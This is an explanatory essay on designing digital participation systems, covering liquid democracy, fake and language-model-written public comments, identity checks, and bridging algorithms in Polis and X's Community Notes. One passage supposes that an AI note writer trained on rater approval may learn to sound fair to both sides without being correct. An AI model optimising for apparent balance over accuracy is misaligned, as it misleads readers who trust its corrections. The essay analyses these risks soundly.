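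Super-voters could often decide results but used this power less than they might have. On average, members with the power to decide a vote reversed the result about a third of the time. Without any delegations, 84.9% of results would have been the same. Kling and colleagues conclude that super-voters used their power "wisely" and helped to stabilise the system. As members gained experience, the rate at which they approved proposals in their own votes fell from about 80% to below 50%, while proposals typically needed two-thirds approval to pass. Including delegated votes kept the approval rate at about 70%, so the party could still reach decisions.

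That conclusion is too generous. A delegate who tossed a coin would reverse about half of the results they could decide, so reversing a third shows only moderate restraint. Delegations changed about 15% of results. Voting with the majority is also not necessarily wise. Delegates did not closely represent the people who chose them either. Before the delegation, they had agreed with those people on 61% of votes, compared with 51% for any two members. The calculation also assumes that people who delegated their votes would otherwise not have voted.

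Kling and colleagues warn that past restraint does not guarantee that abuse won't happen in the future. Members could see how delegates voted and withdraw their delegations, which may have discouraged abuse, but public votes also exposed members to pressure. Many users became inactive after an argument about super-voters, so the perception of concentrated power hurt participation even though most results would have been the same. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) proposes letting people name several acceptable delegates so that software can spread the votes more evenly.

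### Fake comments on net neutrality

All these sites count support, so duplicate accounts can change the result. Comment systems are not supposed to work as votes. A US federal agency that wants to change a rule generally has to publish its proposal, invite comments from anyone and respond to the significant points they raise, but it does not have to follow the majority. Campaigners and politicians still often cite the number of comments as evidence of public opinion, which gives both sides a reason to inflate it.

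In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, proposed to repeal its rules on *net neutrality*, which required internet providers to treat all lawful traffic alike. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the proposal. Its system collected names and addresses without checking them, and it let campaign groups submit comments in bulk. In May 2021 Letitia James, New York's attorney general, reported after an investigation that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

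| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position on repeal | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign funded by broadband companies | 8.5 million | For | Real people, without their consent |
| One 19-year-old student | 7.7 million | Against | Invented |
| Other sources | about 1.6 million | Against | Invented |

The industry campaign paid marketing firms to find supporters, partly by offering gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of the firms fabricated people's consent. Three of the firms agreed to pay more than $4 million in total. James did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though she said their campaign had ignored warning signs. The student used software to submit comments under made-up names.

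The two sides produced similar numbers of fake comments, but the comments as a whole still gave an inaccurate picture of public opinion. In 2018 Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, examined about 800,000 comments that did not appear to come from form letters or automated campaigns, and found that 99.7% opposed repeal. People who write their own comments are unusually motivated, so this figure is not an estimate of what Americans thought, but it shows how thoroughly the fake comments had hidden the near-unanimous opposition in the individual ones.

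The fraud probably did not decide the outcome. The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017 by three votes to two, along party lines, and said it had considered the substance of comments, not their number. The fraud more certainly harmed the people whose names the marketing firms had used and damaged confidence in the comment system.

### Comments written by language models

The net neutrality comments often repeated the same phrases, but language models can write comments that don't. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance programme for people on low incomes. These made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government which comments to remove.

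By 2025 campaigners were using such tools in real disputes. Southern California's air quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments opposing proposed rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The comments were submitted through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. The regulator's board rejected the rules by seven votes to five in June 2025. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in early 2026 that the regulator's staff had contacted a small number of the supposed authors, and that at least three said they had not written to the agency.

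Three denials in a small sample are a reason to investigate, but they do not show how many of the 20,000 comments were fake. Some people may have agreed to send a message and let the software write it, much as earlier campaigns supplied form letters. It is also unclear whether the comments changed any board member's vote, since local businesses and officials also opposed the rules. But the margin was narrow enough for one changed vote to matter, and the comments looked like thousands of separate letters rather than copies of one.

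In the UK, a service called Objector offers to write objections to planning applications for £45. Its customers are residents with a real interest in the outcome, so their objections are not fake. An AI model may help people who lack the time or skill to make a legal argument. But if hundreds of neighbours each send a long letter with different legal points, planning officers must read and answer them all, including any points the model has invented. Stopping duplicate accounts would not reduce this work.

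### One person, one account

Researchers call duplicate or invented identities *Sybils*. An organiser who can easily create them can control any system that gives each account one vote. The defence is to check that each account belongs to a different, eligible person, but every check requires people to reveal something about themselves or excludes those who cannot pass it.

| Check | Example | Weakness against fraud | Cost to honest users |
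|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified name and address | FCC comments, 2017 | One person can submit millions | Very low, but others can use their names |
| Name, postcode and email address | UK petitions | One person can use several email addresses | Low |
| Residents' register and a code by phone or post | Decide Madrid | Someone may use another resident's details | Excludes unregistered people |
| Membership of an organisation | Pirate Party | Depends on checks when people join | Excludes non-members |
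| Official identity details | European Citizens' Initiative in many EU countries | Stolen details | People may fear giving them |
| Existing members vouch for new ones | Grassroots communities | Members can vouch for fake accounts | Excludes people without contacts |

Weak checks can be good enough when the exact count matters little. In 2016 a UK petition for a second referendum on EU membership collected more than 4 million signatures. Officials removed about 77,000 as fraudulent, including many with addresses in Vatican City, which has fewer than a thousand residents. These were only about 2% of the total, and the petition was far above the 100,000-signature threshold without them. But the officials probably missed more careful fraud, and a petition with 99,000 genuine signatures would need only 1,000 false ones to reach the threshold.

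Madrid uses different checks for different actions. According to Decide Madrid, someone with only an email address can join debates and create proposals, but full participation requires a verified account, which is open only to people who are at least 16 and on the municipal register. To verify an account, the site checks personal details against the register and sends a code by phone or post (Manfredi Sánchez and Calvo Rubio, 2019). Having different checks is a sensible compromise, since one fake account posting a bad idea does less harm than a thousand supporting it. For the participatory budget, residents can also submit ideas at 26 city offices, which helps people who have trouble with the website.

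Even so, identity checks affect who takes part. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* notes that a site with several registration steps will attract more motivated users. Those users may have stronger opinions than the public, so a site could remove duplicates but become less representative. People may also avoid signing a petition on a sensitive subject, such as policing or immigration, if they think the government will learn that they signed.

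Cryptography can reduce this conflict. An authority can check that someone is a resident and give them a digital credential. They can later use it to show that they are eligible to sign, without revealing who they are. The system can still detect a second signature with the same credential. The EU-funded project DECODE tested this approach in Barcelona with petitions on Decidim. But someone still has to issue the credentials, so people without the necessary documents remain excluded. The white paper suggests vouching as an alternative for communities that do not want to depend on the state. Vouching would suit a neighbourhood association better than a national petition, because people in a small community are more likely to notice an invented member.

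Identity checks make manipulation harder but do not prevent organised groups of real people from trying it. In Hausladen's simulation, an attacker needed a median of 36 verified accounts to get a weak proposal onto the final ballot. When users could also reject proposals, 25 accounts were enough, because they could vote down competing proposals. A club could find that many members without any of them breaking the rules.

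## Ranking by agreement across opposed groups

An organised club can push a weak proposal up a list that ranks by number of supporters. *Bridging-based ranking* instead favours content approved by people who usually disagree with each other, so 36 votes from one club would count for much less than 36 votes from people with little else in common. The software needs some record of who differs from whom, which it can take from past votes, the accounts people follow or what they read.

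*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Facebook tested this kind of ranking on comments in 2021. Facebook ranked comments higher if they had drawn positive reactions from dissimilar users, judging similarity by each user's network and past activity. In internal experiments, people saw fewer bullying comments and less polarising content, and views of comments rose by 0.69%. Facebook used its own measures of quality, so the test does not show whether users came to understand each other better. But it suggests that a platform can reward broad approval without losing its audience.

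Unlike the Diverse Approval feed that Stray and colleagues tested, Polis and Community Notes, probably the two best-known bridging systems, ask people directly.

### Voting on statements in Polis

Polis is an open-source tool for public consultations. An organiser poses a question and writes a few opening statements. Participants see statements in random order and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements of up to 140 characters but cannot reply to anyone else's, so an insult cannot start a quarrel. Someone who dislikes a statement can vote against it or write a better one.

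The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. The software turns this table into a map on which people who vote alike are close together, then divides the map into groups. Participants don't have to state their party, age or income, and the groups need not match any familiar division.

For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement:

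(agrees + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. If one person has voted and agreed, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1. The *group-informed consensus* score is the product of the estimates for all the groups. Suppose there are two groups, one of 100 people and one of 20, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree in the group of 20 | Total | Consensus score |
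|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 2 | 92 | 91/102 × 3/22 = 0.12 |
| Y | 65 | 13 | 78 | 66/102 × 14/22 = 0.41 |

X wins on raw agreement by 92 to 78, but Y scores much higher on consensus. Because the score is a product, the small group has as much influence as the large one. With only two supporters in the small group, X could not score above 0.14 even if all 100 people in the large group agreed with it. The method prevents the large group from outvoting the 20 people in the small one, but it also lets those 20 keep a statement that 92 of 120 people support away from the top of the list.

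In real consultations, most participants never vote on most statements. One drew tens of thousands of people, who wrote thousands of statements and cast millions of votes. Some platforms predict the missing votes, but Goldberg and colleagues warn that people may feel disenfranchised if software is used to fill in their votes. Interpreting the results in depth can also take an organiser dozens of hours. Participants don't exchange reasons, so a Polis vote is closer to a detailed opinion poll than to a debate, and organisers often combine it with meetings where people can argue.

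### Uber in Taiwan

The most famous Polis consultation took place in Taiwan, where the government had to decide how to regulate Uber drivers, who were competing with licensed taxis. According to *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival*, more than 4,000 citizens took part over four weeks, and legislators turned the results into law. The white paper dates this to 2018, but other accounts, which are probably right, put the vote in 2015 and the new rules in 2016.

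The consultation was part of a wider programme called vTaiwan, which had covered 26 issues by 2018. By an often-repeated count, about 80% of them had led to government action. That action could fall short of a new law, and the government was free to ignore any result. Officials may also have been more willing to submit issues on which they already wanted to act. The Uber case is good evidence that a Polis vote can feed into legislation, but the 80% figure does not measure how much influence the votes had.

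### How Community Notes scores a note

X uses bridging to decide which corrections to attach to posts. In Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software then looks for values that best reproduce all the ratings with this formula:

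predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- **μ** is the general mean, the same for every rating.
- **i_u** is the rater term, which is high for people who call most notes helpful.
- **i_n** is the note term, which is high for notes that get better ratings than the rest of the formula would predict.
- **f_u** and **f_n** are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

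If two people keep rating the same notes in opposite ways, the software places them on opposite sides of zero. It does this without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. On X, the negative side is mostly left-leaning and the positive side mostly right-leaning (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*).

Suppose that μ is 0.3, that all raters are equally generous (a rater term of 0), and that four in five raters lean right. Right-leaning raters have a factor of 0.5 and left-leaning raters have a factor of −0.5.

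| | Note term | Viewpoint factor | Rating from the right | Rating from the left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Note B | 0.42 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Note A has the higher average, but X would show only Note B under the post, because X decides whether to show a note by its note term alone. If a straight line is drawn through a graph of a note's ratings against its raters' viewpoints, the slope of the line is the note's viewpoint factor. The note term is how far the line is above or below an ordinary rating at the centre of the graph. Enthusiasm from one side mostly makes the line steeper. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the method, uses the note term as the score because it measures the helpfulness that neither the raters' viewpoints nor their leniency can explain. In tests, the method did better than a simple average or a supermajority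 vote.

To be approved, a note currently needs a note term of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some smaller checks, according to *Needs More Ratings* by Laprevotte (2026). X labels a note "not helpful" if its note term is −0.08 or below, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Notes in between "need more ratings". Since November 2025, X has also had a second scoring model, which can approve some notes that have fewer ratings.

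The threshold of 0.40 is stricter than it looks. The software pulls every note term towards zero, which has roughly the same effect as starting each note with nine neutral ratings. If k is the number of ratings, and r is the average support left after subtracting the other terms, then

note term ≈ r × k ÷ (k + 9)

A note needs an r of about 0.44 to reach 0.40 if it has 100 ratings, and 0.76 if it has only 10. This stricter requirement helps prevent a note from being shown just because a few early raters liked it, but a good note on an obscure post may never qualify. Laprevotte examined 529,847 waiting notes that had met all the main model's other conditions. About a third would have passed if they had kept receiving similar ratings. Among the older notes in this third, 44% got no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

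### Effective notes that arrive late

Notes reduce sharing once they appear, though unlike a limit on forwarding, they leave people free to share the post. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received notes with a weighted mix of similar posts that did not, and found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Another study found that reposts fell by 62% and that authors became more likely to delete their posts. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), all of whom work on Community Notes, cite both results in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

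However, the average note appears 26 hours after the post, and research that Laprevotte cites found that roughly 80% of a post's engagement comes before its note. Suppose a false post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and its note appears after 800. If the note cuts the remaining 200 by 46%, it prevents 92 reposts, or about 9% of the total. This may be why a study of the feature's gradual introduction found only a limited effect on overall engagement with misinformation.

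Most notes never appear. By January 2025 volunteers had written 1.85 million, of which X rated 7.9% helpful and 4.0% not helpful, while 88.1% still needed more ratings. X showed a slightly larger share, 10.7%, of the 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. Many of the others were presumably poor, but some were accurate. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, cites a study of misleading posts for which somebody had proposed an accurate note. X never showed the note on 74% of those posts. The Board also cites an analysis of five prominent accounts that spread false information during the 2024 riots after the Southport stabbings in England. One of their 1,060 posts at the height of the riots received a note.

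Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of at least five notes that X has already shown. Applied to past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, an increase of 39%. Where both systems showed a note, the rule was typically about an hour faster, a small gain on a delay of 26 hours. The added notes were slightly worse. Among raters to whom X had shown notes at random, about 86% of verdicts on the added notes were favourable, compared with 91% for the notes X's own system showed.

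### Meta's version

In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduce notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, using the algorithm X had published. Meta could show a post to fewer people if a fact-checker rated it false, but notes do not reduce a post's distribution, according to Meta's *Community Notes* page. In September 2025 the company said it had published about 6% of proposed notes.

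Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when it expanded the programme. In March 2026 the Board advised against introducing notes during conflicts or in countries with a history of large disinformation networks. The Board also wanted Meta to stay out of repressive countries until Meta could prove that contributors' identities were safe. In *Community Notes PAO*, Meta promised to consider these criteria and report on them, which it described as implementing the recommendation in part. By 9 September 2026 Meta had fully launched notes only in the United States, but had begun tests in 16 Latin American countries. One is Nicaragua, whose government has jailed and exiled critics. Meta had not yet started publishing notes there, but people could already sign up as contributors.

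### Notes written by language models

A shortage of willing writers also limits the number of notes. In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed letting language models write notes while only people rated them. X accepted the first AI writer that September. Outside developers can run their own AI writers. Each must first pass tests of its sources and tone, and can submit more notes a day if a larger share of its notes are displayed.

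A year later, X was showing 86% more notes a day. Miller and colleagues attribute part of the increase to AI writers, but how much is unclear because X had also introduced its second scoring model in the meantime. In June 2026, the Community Writer, an AI writer built by X's own team, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. Its notes used only 22% of the volunteers' ratings, partly because it deletes notes that seem likely to fail based on early ratings. This leaves more of the scarce ratings for other writers' notes.

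Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. It could also mean that fast software discourages volunteers from writing.

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all preferred the AI's notes, though the advantage shrank towards the extremes. Yet X showed only 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. This is probably because X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51 for human notes). When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the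 AI's notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

X has since added Collaborative Notes, in which an experienced contributor has an AI draft a note, and other people rate it and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how the software then revises the text. Meta does not plan to accept notes from AI writers, although its contributors may use AI to help write them.

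### Agreement and truth

Groups that usually disagree can agree on a false belief or split over a true one. Suppose left-leaning raters all accept an accurate note about an election and right-leaning raters all reject it. The formula treats this note like Note A with the sides reversed, and X does not show it. Corrections may therefore rarely appear on the subjects where they matter most. Research submitted to the Oversight Board found that about half of notes concerned "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle, while well-sourced notes on charged political events often went unpublished.

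Defenders can reply that the notes X does show are usually right. Medical researchers who checked notes about COVID-19 vaccines found 97% entirely accurate. Those notes cover one subject with plenty of authoritative sources, but the finding fits the way the system works, since a careless note gives at least one side a reason to reject it. Bridging seems to let few false corrections through, while leaving many accurate notes unshown. These omissions could do harm if readers assume that a post without a note is accurate, much as labelling only a few false stories can increase trust in the rest.

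The accuracy of notes also depends on professional fact-checkers, who are among the sources that X's contributors cite most often, so a platform that replaces fact-checkers with notes may weaken the notes too. AI writers add a newer risk, because X trained one of the Community Writer's models on what raters had previously found helpful. Such a model may learn to sound fair to both sides as well as to be correct, and raters who do not check the sources could fail to notice when a note sounds fair but is wrong.

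### Minorities that are outvoted in every group

Polis protects a minority that votes as a separate group, but offers little protection to one scattered among the other groups. Suppose that 12 of the 120 participants in the earlier example belong to a small religious community, ten in the large group and two in the small one. Somebody proposes that the city should refuse them a place of worship, and everyone outside the community agrees. The statement gets 90 of 100 votes in the large group and 18 of 20 in the small one, for a score of 91/102 × 19/22 = 0.77. This is much higher than Statement Y's score, and the software presents the statement as common ground.

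The Oversight Board fears the same result from notes, because majorities that disagree about other things may share a prejudice that serves as the "bridge" between them. South Asian organisations gave it some evidence that majorities dominate Community Notes in India, where divisions of religion, caste, language and party overlap. The Board could not tell how common the problem was.

X's formula makes this more likely because it gives each person a single viewpoint factor. If a country's raters divide mainly between two parties, that factor won't show that both parties' supporters belong to the same ethnic majority. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses only one factor "to avoid overfitting". With few ratings per note, extra factors might pick up chance patterns. X expects to add more factors as its data grow.

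Experts told the Board that nothing technical prevents an algorithm from handling several divisions at once. This would help only where enough minority members rate notes, which is least likely where they have poor internet access or fear reprisals. A stronger defence of bridging is that the usual alternative, majority vote, is no better, since 108 of 120 people would win that too. Even so, a high score does not prove that a proposal is fair to everyone, and a consultation still needs rules about what it may decide.

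### Bland statements and useful conflict

A statement can also win broad agreement because it commits nobody to anything. If 95 people in the large group and 19 in the small one agree that "the city should have safe roads", the score is 96/102 × 20/22 = 0.86, more than twice that of Statement Y. Goldberg and colleagues list generic, insubstantial content among the risks of bridging. They also point out that democracy needs protest and open disagreement. A campaign for an unpopular reform would rank low even if it had a good case.

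Vague statements are less of a problem in Community Notes because each note has to address a specific post. Raters can mark a note that misses the post's key point, and few are likely to find an empty note helpful. In a consultation, more depends on the organiser. A legislator can act on "drivers should carry passenger insurance" but not on "transport should be fair", so the organiser can start with concrete proposals and ask participants for more of them. Polis also shows which statements are typical of each group, so anyone who looks beyond the consensus list can still see the disagreements.

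### Coordinated raters

A campaign to promote a bad note has to produce support on both sides, which is harder than collecting votes from one. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), a team from Stanford and X, show that coordinated raters can still fake agreement between opposing groups, and report that X has introduced countermeasures.

Blocking a good note is easier, because the campaign only has to prevent agreement. In the simulations of *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. The Columbia Journalism Review describes what looks like a real example, in which a note correcting a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note "not helpful",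 and about a day later the note lost its status. Ordinary ratings might have caused this, but researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

X briefly holds back new notes to collect more ratings and looks for groups of accounts that rate together. Meta requires contributors to have an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. It told the Oversight Board that it had found no coordinated manipulation so far. The Board was not convinced that these safeguards would be enough, particularly once AI agents make it cheap to run many accounts.

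In Laprevotte's tests, the proposed display rule made notes harder to suppress but easier to promote. One established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's present system, but only 5.6% with the rule added. The share of targeted notes that five accounts could get displayed rose from 4.0% to 17.7%.

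## Turning democratic values into tested design requirements

A simulation can show how many accounts it takes to promote a bad note, but testing whether a site is democratic requires first deciding what "democratic" means, and political theorists disagree about that. In *value-sensitive design*, designers name the values a product should serve, turn each value into features, and check whether the features work as intended.

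### Four views of democracy

In his doctoral thesis, *Bursting the Filter Bubble* (2015), Bozdağ compared four views of democracy and asked what supporters of each would find wrong with a filter bubble. He and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven also published this part of the thesis as *Breaking the filter bubble* (2015).

| View | Main value | Objection to a filter bubble | Suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|
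| Liberal | Free choice | Hidden software chooses for the reader | Shows readers how the filter works and lets them change it |
| Deliberative | Decisions based on good reasons | Readers never test their views against other arguments | Puts arguments for and against side by side |
| Republican | Freedom from arbitrary power | Citizens miss news of abuses, and their protests reach few people | Alerts people to official decisions and spreads objections widely |
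| Agonistic | Open conflict between opponents who accept each other's right to speak | Minority and radical voices disappear | Gives minority views extra prominence |

These views can lead to opposite judgments of the same feature. Suppose a site tells a reader that 90% of her news comes from one side, and she decides to keep it that way. A liberal would be satisfied because the reader made an informed choice, but a deliberative democrat would not, because the reader still hears only one set of arguments. A republican would want to know whether the reader will find out that the council plans to sell the local park, and an agonist would want to know whether the people who use the park can reach her.

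Agonists also distrust consensus. The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that in an unequal society, "the common good" is likely to express the interests of dominant groups. On this view, a consultation tool that highlights agreement, such as Polis, may hide the conflicts that most need attention.

Bozdağ found 15 tools for fighting filter bubbles in the first half of 2014, all of which served liberal or deliberative aims. But he searched partly through papers that cited one early experiment and partly with terms such as "filter bubble", so he could easily have missed republican or agonistic tools that their makers described differently. He mentions one such tool, a Turkish project that maps the links between property developers, the government and media owners.

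Some of the tools did not achieve their aims. The browser add-on Balancer showed people how far their reading leaned left or right to encourage them to balance it, but most did not change what they read. Researchers at Microsoft's search engine Bing studied 179,195 people who searched for news, and gave some of them results from both liberal and conservative sources. These people did not click on more pages from the other side. When the researchers pursued the same deliberative aim by choosing opposing pages whose language resembled the user's own, they saw a 25% shift towards the centre.

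Designers can also measure whether a platform meets agonistic requirements. In an earlier study, Bozdağ and colleagues examined about 10 million tweets, following roughly 2,000 users each in Turkey and the Netherlands. Minorities in the two countries tweeted about equally often, but those in Turkey reached far fewer other users, a difference that counting minority posts would have missed.

Better evidence about filter bubbles will not settle which democratic ideal to adopt. Dommett and Verovšek (2021), in *Promoting Democracy in the Digital Public Sphere*, describe how the British government based part of its internet policy on the danger of echo chambers, but a House of Lords committee then found no strong evidence for them. They recommend that policymakers first choose a democratic ideal and then look for the conditions that promote it. Their example is the eighteenth-century coffeehouse,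 as described by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, where people of different classes read and argued at shared tables. They take two benchmarks from it: communities that mix people from different parts of society, and a shared stock of public knowledge.

This advice helps because a city can measure how mixed its discussions are without first proving that filter bubbles exist. But policymakers still need evidence that a given feature will make discussions more mixed, and the Bing study shows that the obvious feature may fail to do so.

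### Three conditions for participation

The Leiden researchers leave trade-offs between values to each society. In *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival*, they nevertheless set three conditions that any public participation process should meet:

- **Transparent.** Participants know how the process works, and anyone can trace how their contributions led to the result.
- **Open and fair.** Everyone who wants to take part can do so as an equal, including people who have trouble with the technology or the language.
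- **Fit for purpose.** The process resists fraud, abuse and disinformation, and makes good use of what participants know.

They conclude that the Conference on the Future of Europe met none of the three. Its website accepted contributions in all 24 official EU languages, which informed four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens. A plenary of citizens and politicians then debated the panels' recommendations. The researchers object that nobody could follow how the contributions became the final proposals, and that only the small groups in the panels and plenary really deliberated and decided. They also doubt that the result represented what Europeans wanted, and ask how far politicians and experts had shaped it.

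The first objection is the most serious, because a government can ignore proposals more easily if nobody can show where they came from. The second depends on one's view of democracy. The panel had only 800 members, compared with 52,000 people active on the website, but a random sample usually represents the public better than volunteers do. The researchers accept that random selection produces more representative advice, but they also call it a barrier to participation. A city may have to choose between letting everyone deliberate and selecting deliberators who resemble the population. The third objection consists of unanswered questions, which justify doubt but do not prove that the process was unfit.

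The conditions are too general to test as they stand. To test transparency, a city could draw 100 contributions at random and ask an outsider to find out what happened to each one. If the outsider can trace only 40, the process fails the test. To test openness, the city could compare participants' ages and districts with census data. To test resistance to fraud, it could hire a team to try to get a fake proposal onto the shortlist.

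### Why a successful pilot can mislead

The Leiden researchers want designers to combine formal models and behavioural experiments with observational studies of what people do on real sites. Causes are harder to separate in observational studies, but the behaviour is natural. The researchers object to the current practice of trial and error because each failure reduces public trust.

"Filter Bubbles, Social Bots and Fake News as Unintended Effects of Platform Design" advises cities to keep experiments small, but warns that small experiments may not predict what happens in a large population. It borrows the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase "more is different". Suppose a city tests a list that puts the most-supported proposals first. The pilot has 20 proposals, and each participant reads the top ten, so half of the proposals get readers. The city then opens the site to everyone and receives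 2,000 proposals. If people still read only the top ten, just 0.5% of the proposals get readers, and a flaw that was minor in the pilot becomes serious.

Experiments on whole groups are also expensive. If members influence each other, 1,000 people in 20 groups provide closer to 20 independent observations than 1,000.

The researchers propose a *digital twin*, a computer model that they would fit closely to a real system and then change in ways they could not change the original. NASA uses such models to predict how radiation will affect a spacecraft once it is out of reach. For a consultation, researchers could start with observations of small groups and use the twin to simulate millions of users under different rules.

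This would catch the problem with the 2,000 proposals, because that problem follows from simple arithmetic. It would be less useful where people behave differently on a larger scale. A property company has no reason to organise supporters for a pilot with 50 participants, but it may do so when a whole city is voting on its land. A twin based on the pilot would contain no such campaign unless the modellers thought to add one. The researchers' warning about small pilots therefore also applies to twins based on them.

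### Simulated citizens

The EU has funded an attempt to build such twins for social networks. CORDIS's *TWin of Online Social Networks*, a report on the project's first year, describes a model of the platform, simulated users run by language models, and a working site where people and simulated users can interact. One early result shows how much the simulations depend on the modellers' assumptions, because outcomes such as polarisation changed when the modellers took into account how successful users had been before.

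Keijzer, Mäs and Flache showed, by simulating attraction and repulsion, that the assumed form of social influence matters at least as much. A city that does not know how its residents react to opposing views should run the model under both assumptions and be wary of any design that works under only one.

Language models might reduce the guesswork by imitating particular people. In one study, researchers used language models and two-hour interviews to build digital twins of over 1,000 people, and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on a standard American survey. Relative accuracy adjusts for how often people change their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers when they retake a survey, and their twins match 68% of the original answers, the relative accuracy is 68 ÷ 80 = 85%.

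*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) later reported less favorable test results. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they imitated, and were only modestly more accurate than answers from the same language model without the personal details.

A model can have high accuracy but a low correlation. Suppose 90 of 100 residents support a new cycle lane, and a model predicts that all 100 do. The model is 90% accurate but identifies none of the ten who object. For a participation tool, those ten may matter most, since they could be the shopkeepers who would lose their delivery bays. The same paper lists stereotyping and too little variation between individuals among the twins' main faults. It also reports that the twins are too rational, so simulated residents might judge each proposal on its merits when real residents would click on whatever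 came first.

In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) tested several ways of imitating X users in English and German. They argue that researchers should check a simulation's realism in the setting they built it for. By that standard, a twin that writes convincing posts on X needs a separate check before anyone uses it to predict how residents will discuss a budget.

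### An illustration: ordering a city's proposals

An invented city expects 600 proposals and 6,000 participants. If each participant reads ten proposals, there will be 60,000 readings, or an average of 100 per proposal. The city decides that every proposal should get at least 50 readings. These figures are illustrative, and a real city would have to choose its own.

| Order | Value served | Foreseeable distortion | Measurement | Change course if |
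|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | Every proposal gets a turn at the top | Timing decides who gets readers | Readings per proposal | More than 10% of proposals get fewer than 50 readings |
| Most supported first | Residents see what the most people want | Early leaders stay ahead because they are visible | Support per reading in a test group that sees a random order and no counts | Hidden proposals do at least three quarters as well as the top 20 |
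| Random | Every author has an equal chance | Residents tire of weak or duplicate proposals | Proposals read per resident | The average falls below five |
| Cross-group support first | Opposing groups can accept the result | Vague proposals rise and minority demands sink | Whether officials can cost each of the top 20, and who wrote them | More than five are too vague to cost, or a minority that wrote 20% of all proposals has fewer than two |

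Listing the newest proposals first works well if they arrive steadily. With 20 new proposals and 200 visitors a day, and each visitor reading the ten newest, a proposal stays in the top ten for half a day and gets about 100 readings. But people often wait for the deadline. If 300 proposals arrive on the last day, each gets about seven readings (200 × 10 ÷ 300), a drop that a pilot without a deadline would not reveal.

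When the most-supported proposals come first, a large total may reflect a good idea or a high place on the list. The city can separate the two with a test group of 600 residents, dividing its readings among the top 20 proposals and 20 others drawn by lot. Each proposal then gets 150 readings. If the group were shown all 600 proposals, each would get only ten readings, and one supporter more or less would change its support rate by ten percentage points. If the top 20 get support from 30% of their readers and the others from 24%, the others do 80% as well. That is above the limit, so the city should change the order.

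Random order can meet the city's minimum of 50 readings per proposal only if residents read at least five proposals each, which gives 30,000 readings in total. Below that, an equal chance of being read is worth little because residents read so few proposals. Merging duplicates might solve the problem without changing the order.

Ranking proposals by cross-group support requires the city to keep voting records, which some residents will not want. Even if the city filled the top 20 places by lot, a minority with 20% of the proposals would get fewer than two places about 7% of the time, so a result below the limit should lead to an investigation before anyone concludes that the ranking is unfair.

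Random order is probably the best to start with, because it also provides evidence for choosing another order. Every proposal gets a similar number of readers, so the city can measure support for each without the effect of its position. It can then use these results to draw up a shortlist by total support, by cross-group support, or in proportion to the size of each group.

Someone must also have the power to change the order. In *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019) call the rules for changing the rules a *constitutional layer*. They draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities managed shared resources more sustainably when members helped make and revise the rules. Platform designers usually decide alone, often by A/B testing, showing two versions to different users and keeping the one that scores better.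 Frey and colleagues point out that this leaves open who chose the score. They add that suggestion boxes and non-binding polls can make a system seem legitimate without giving users any power.

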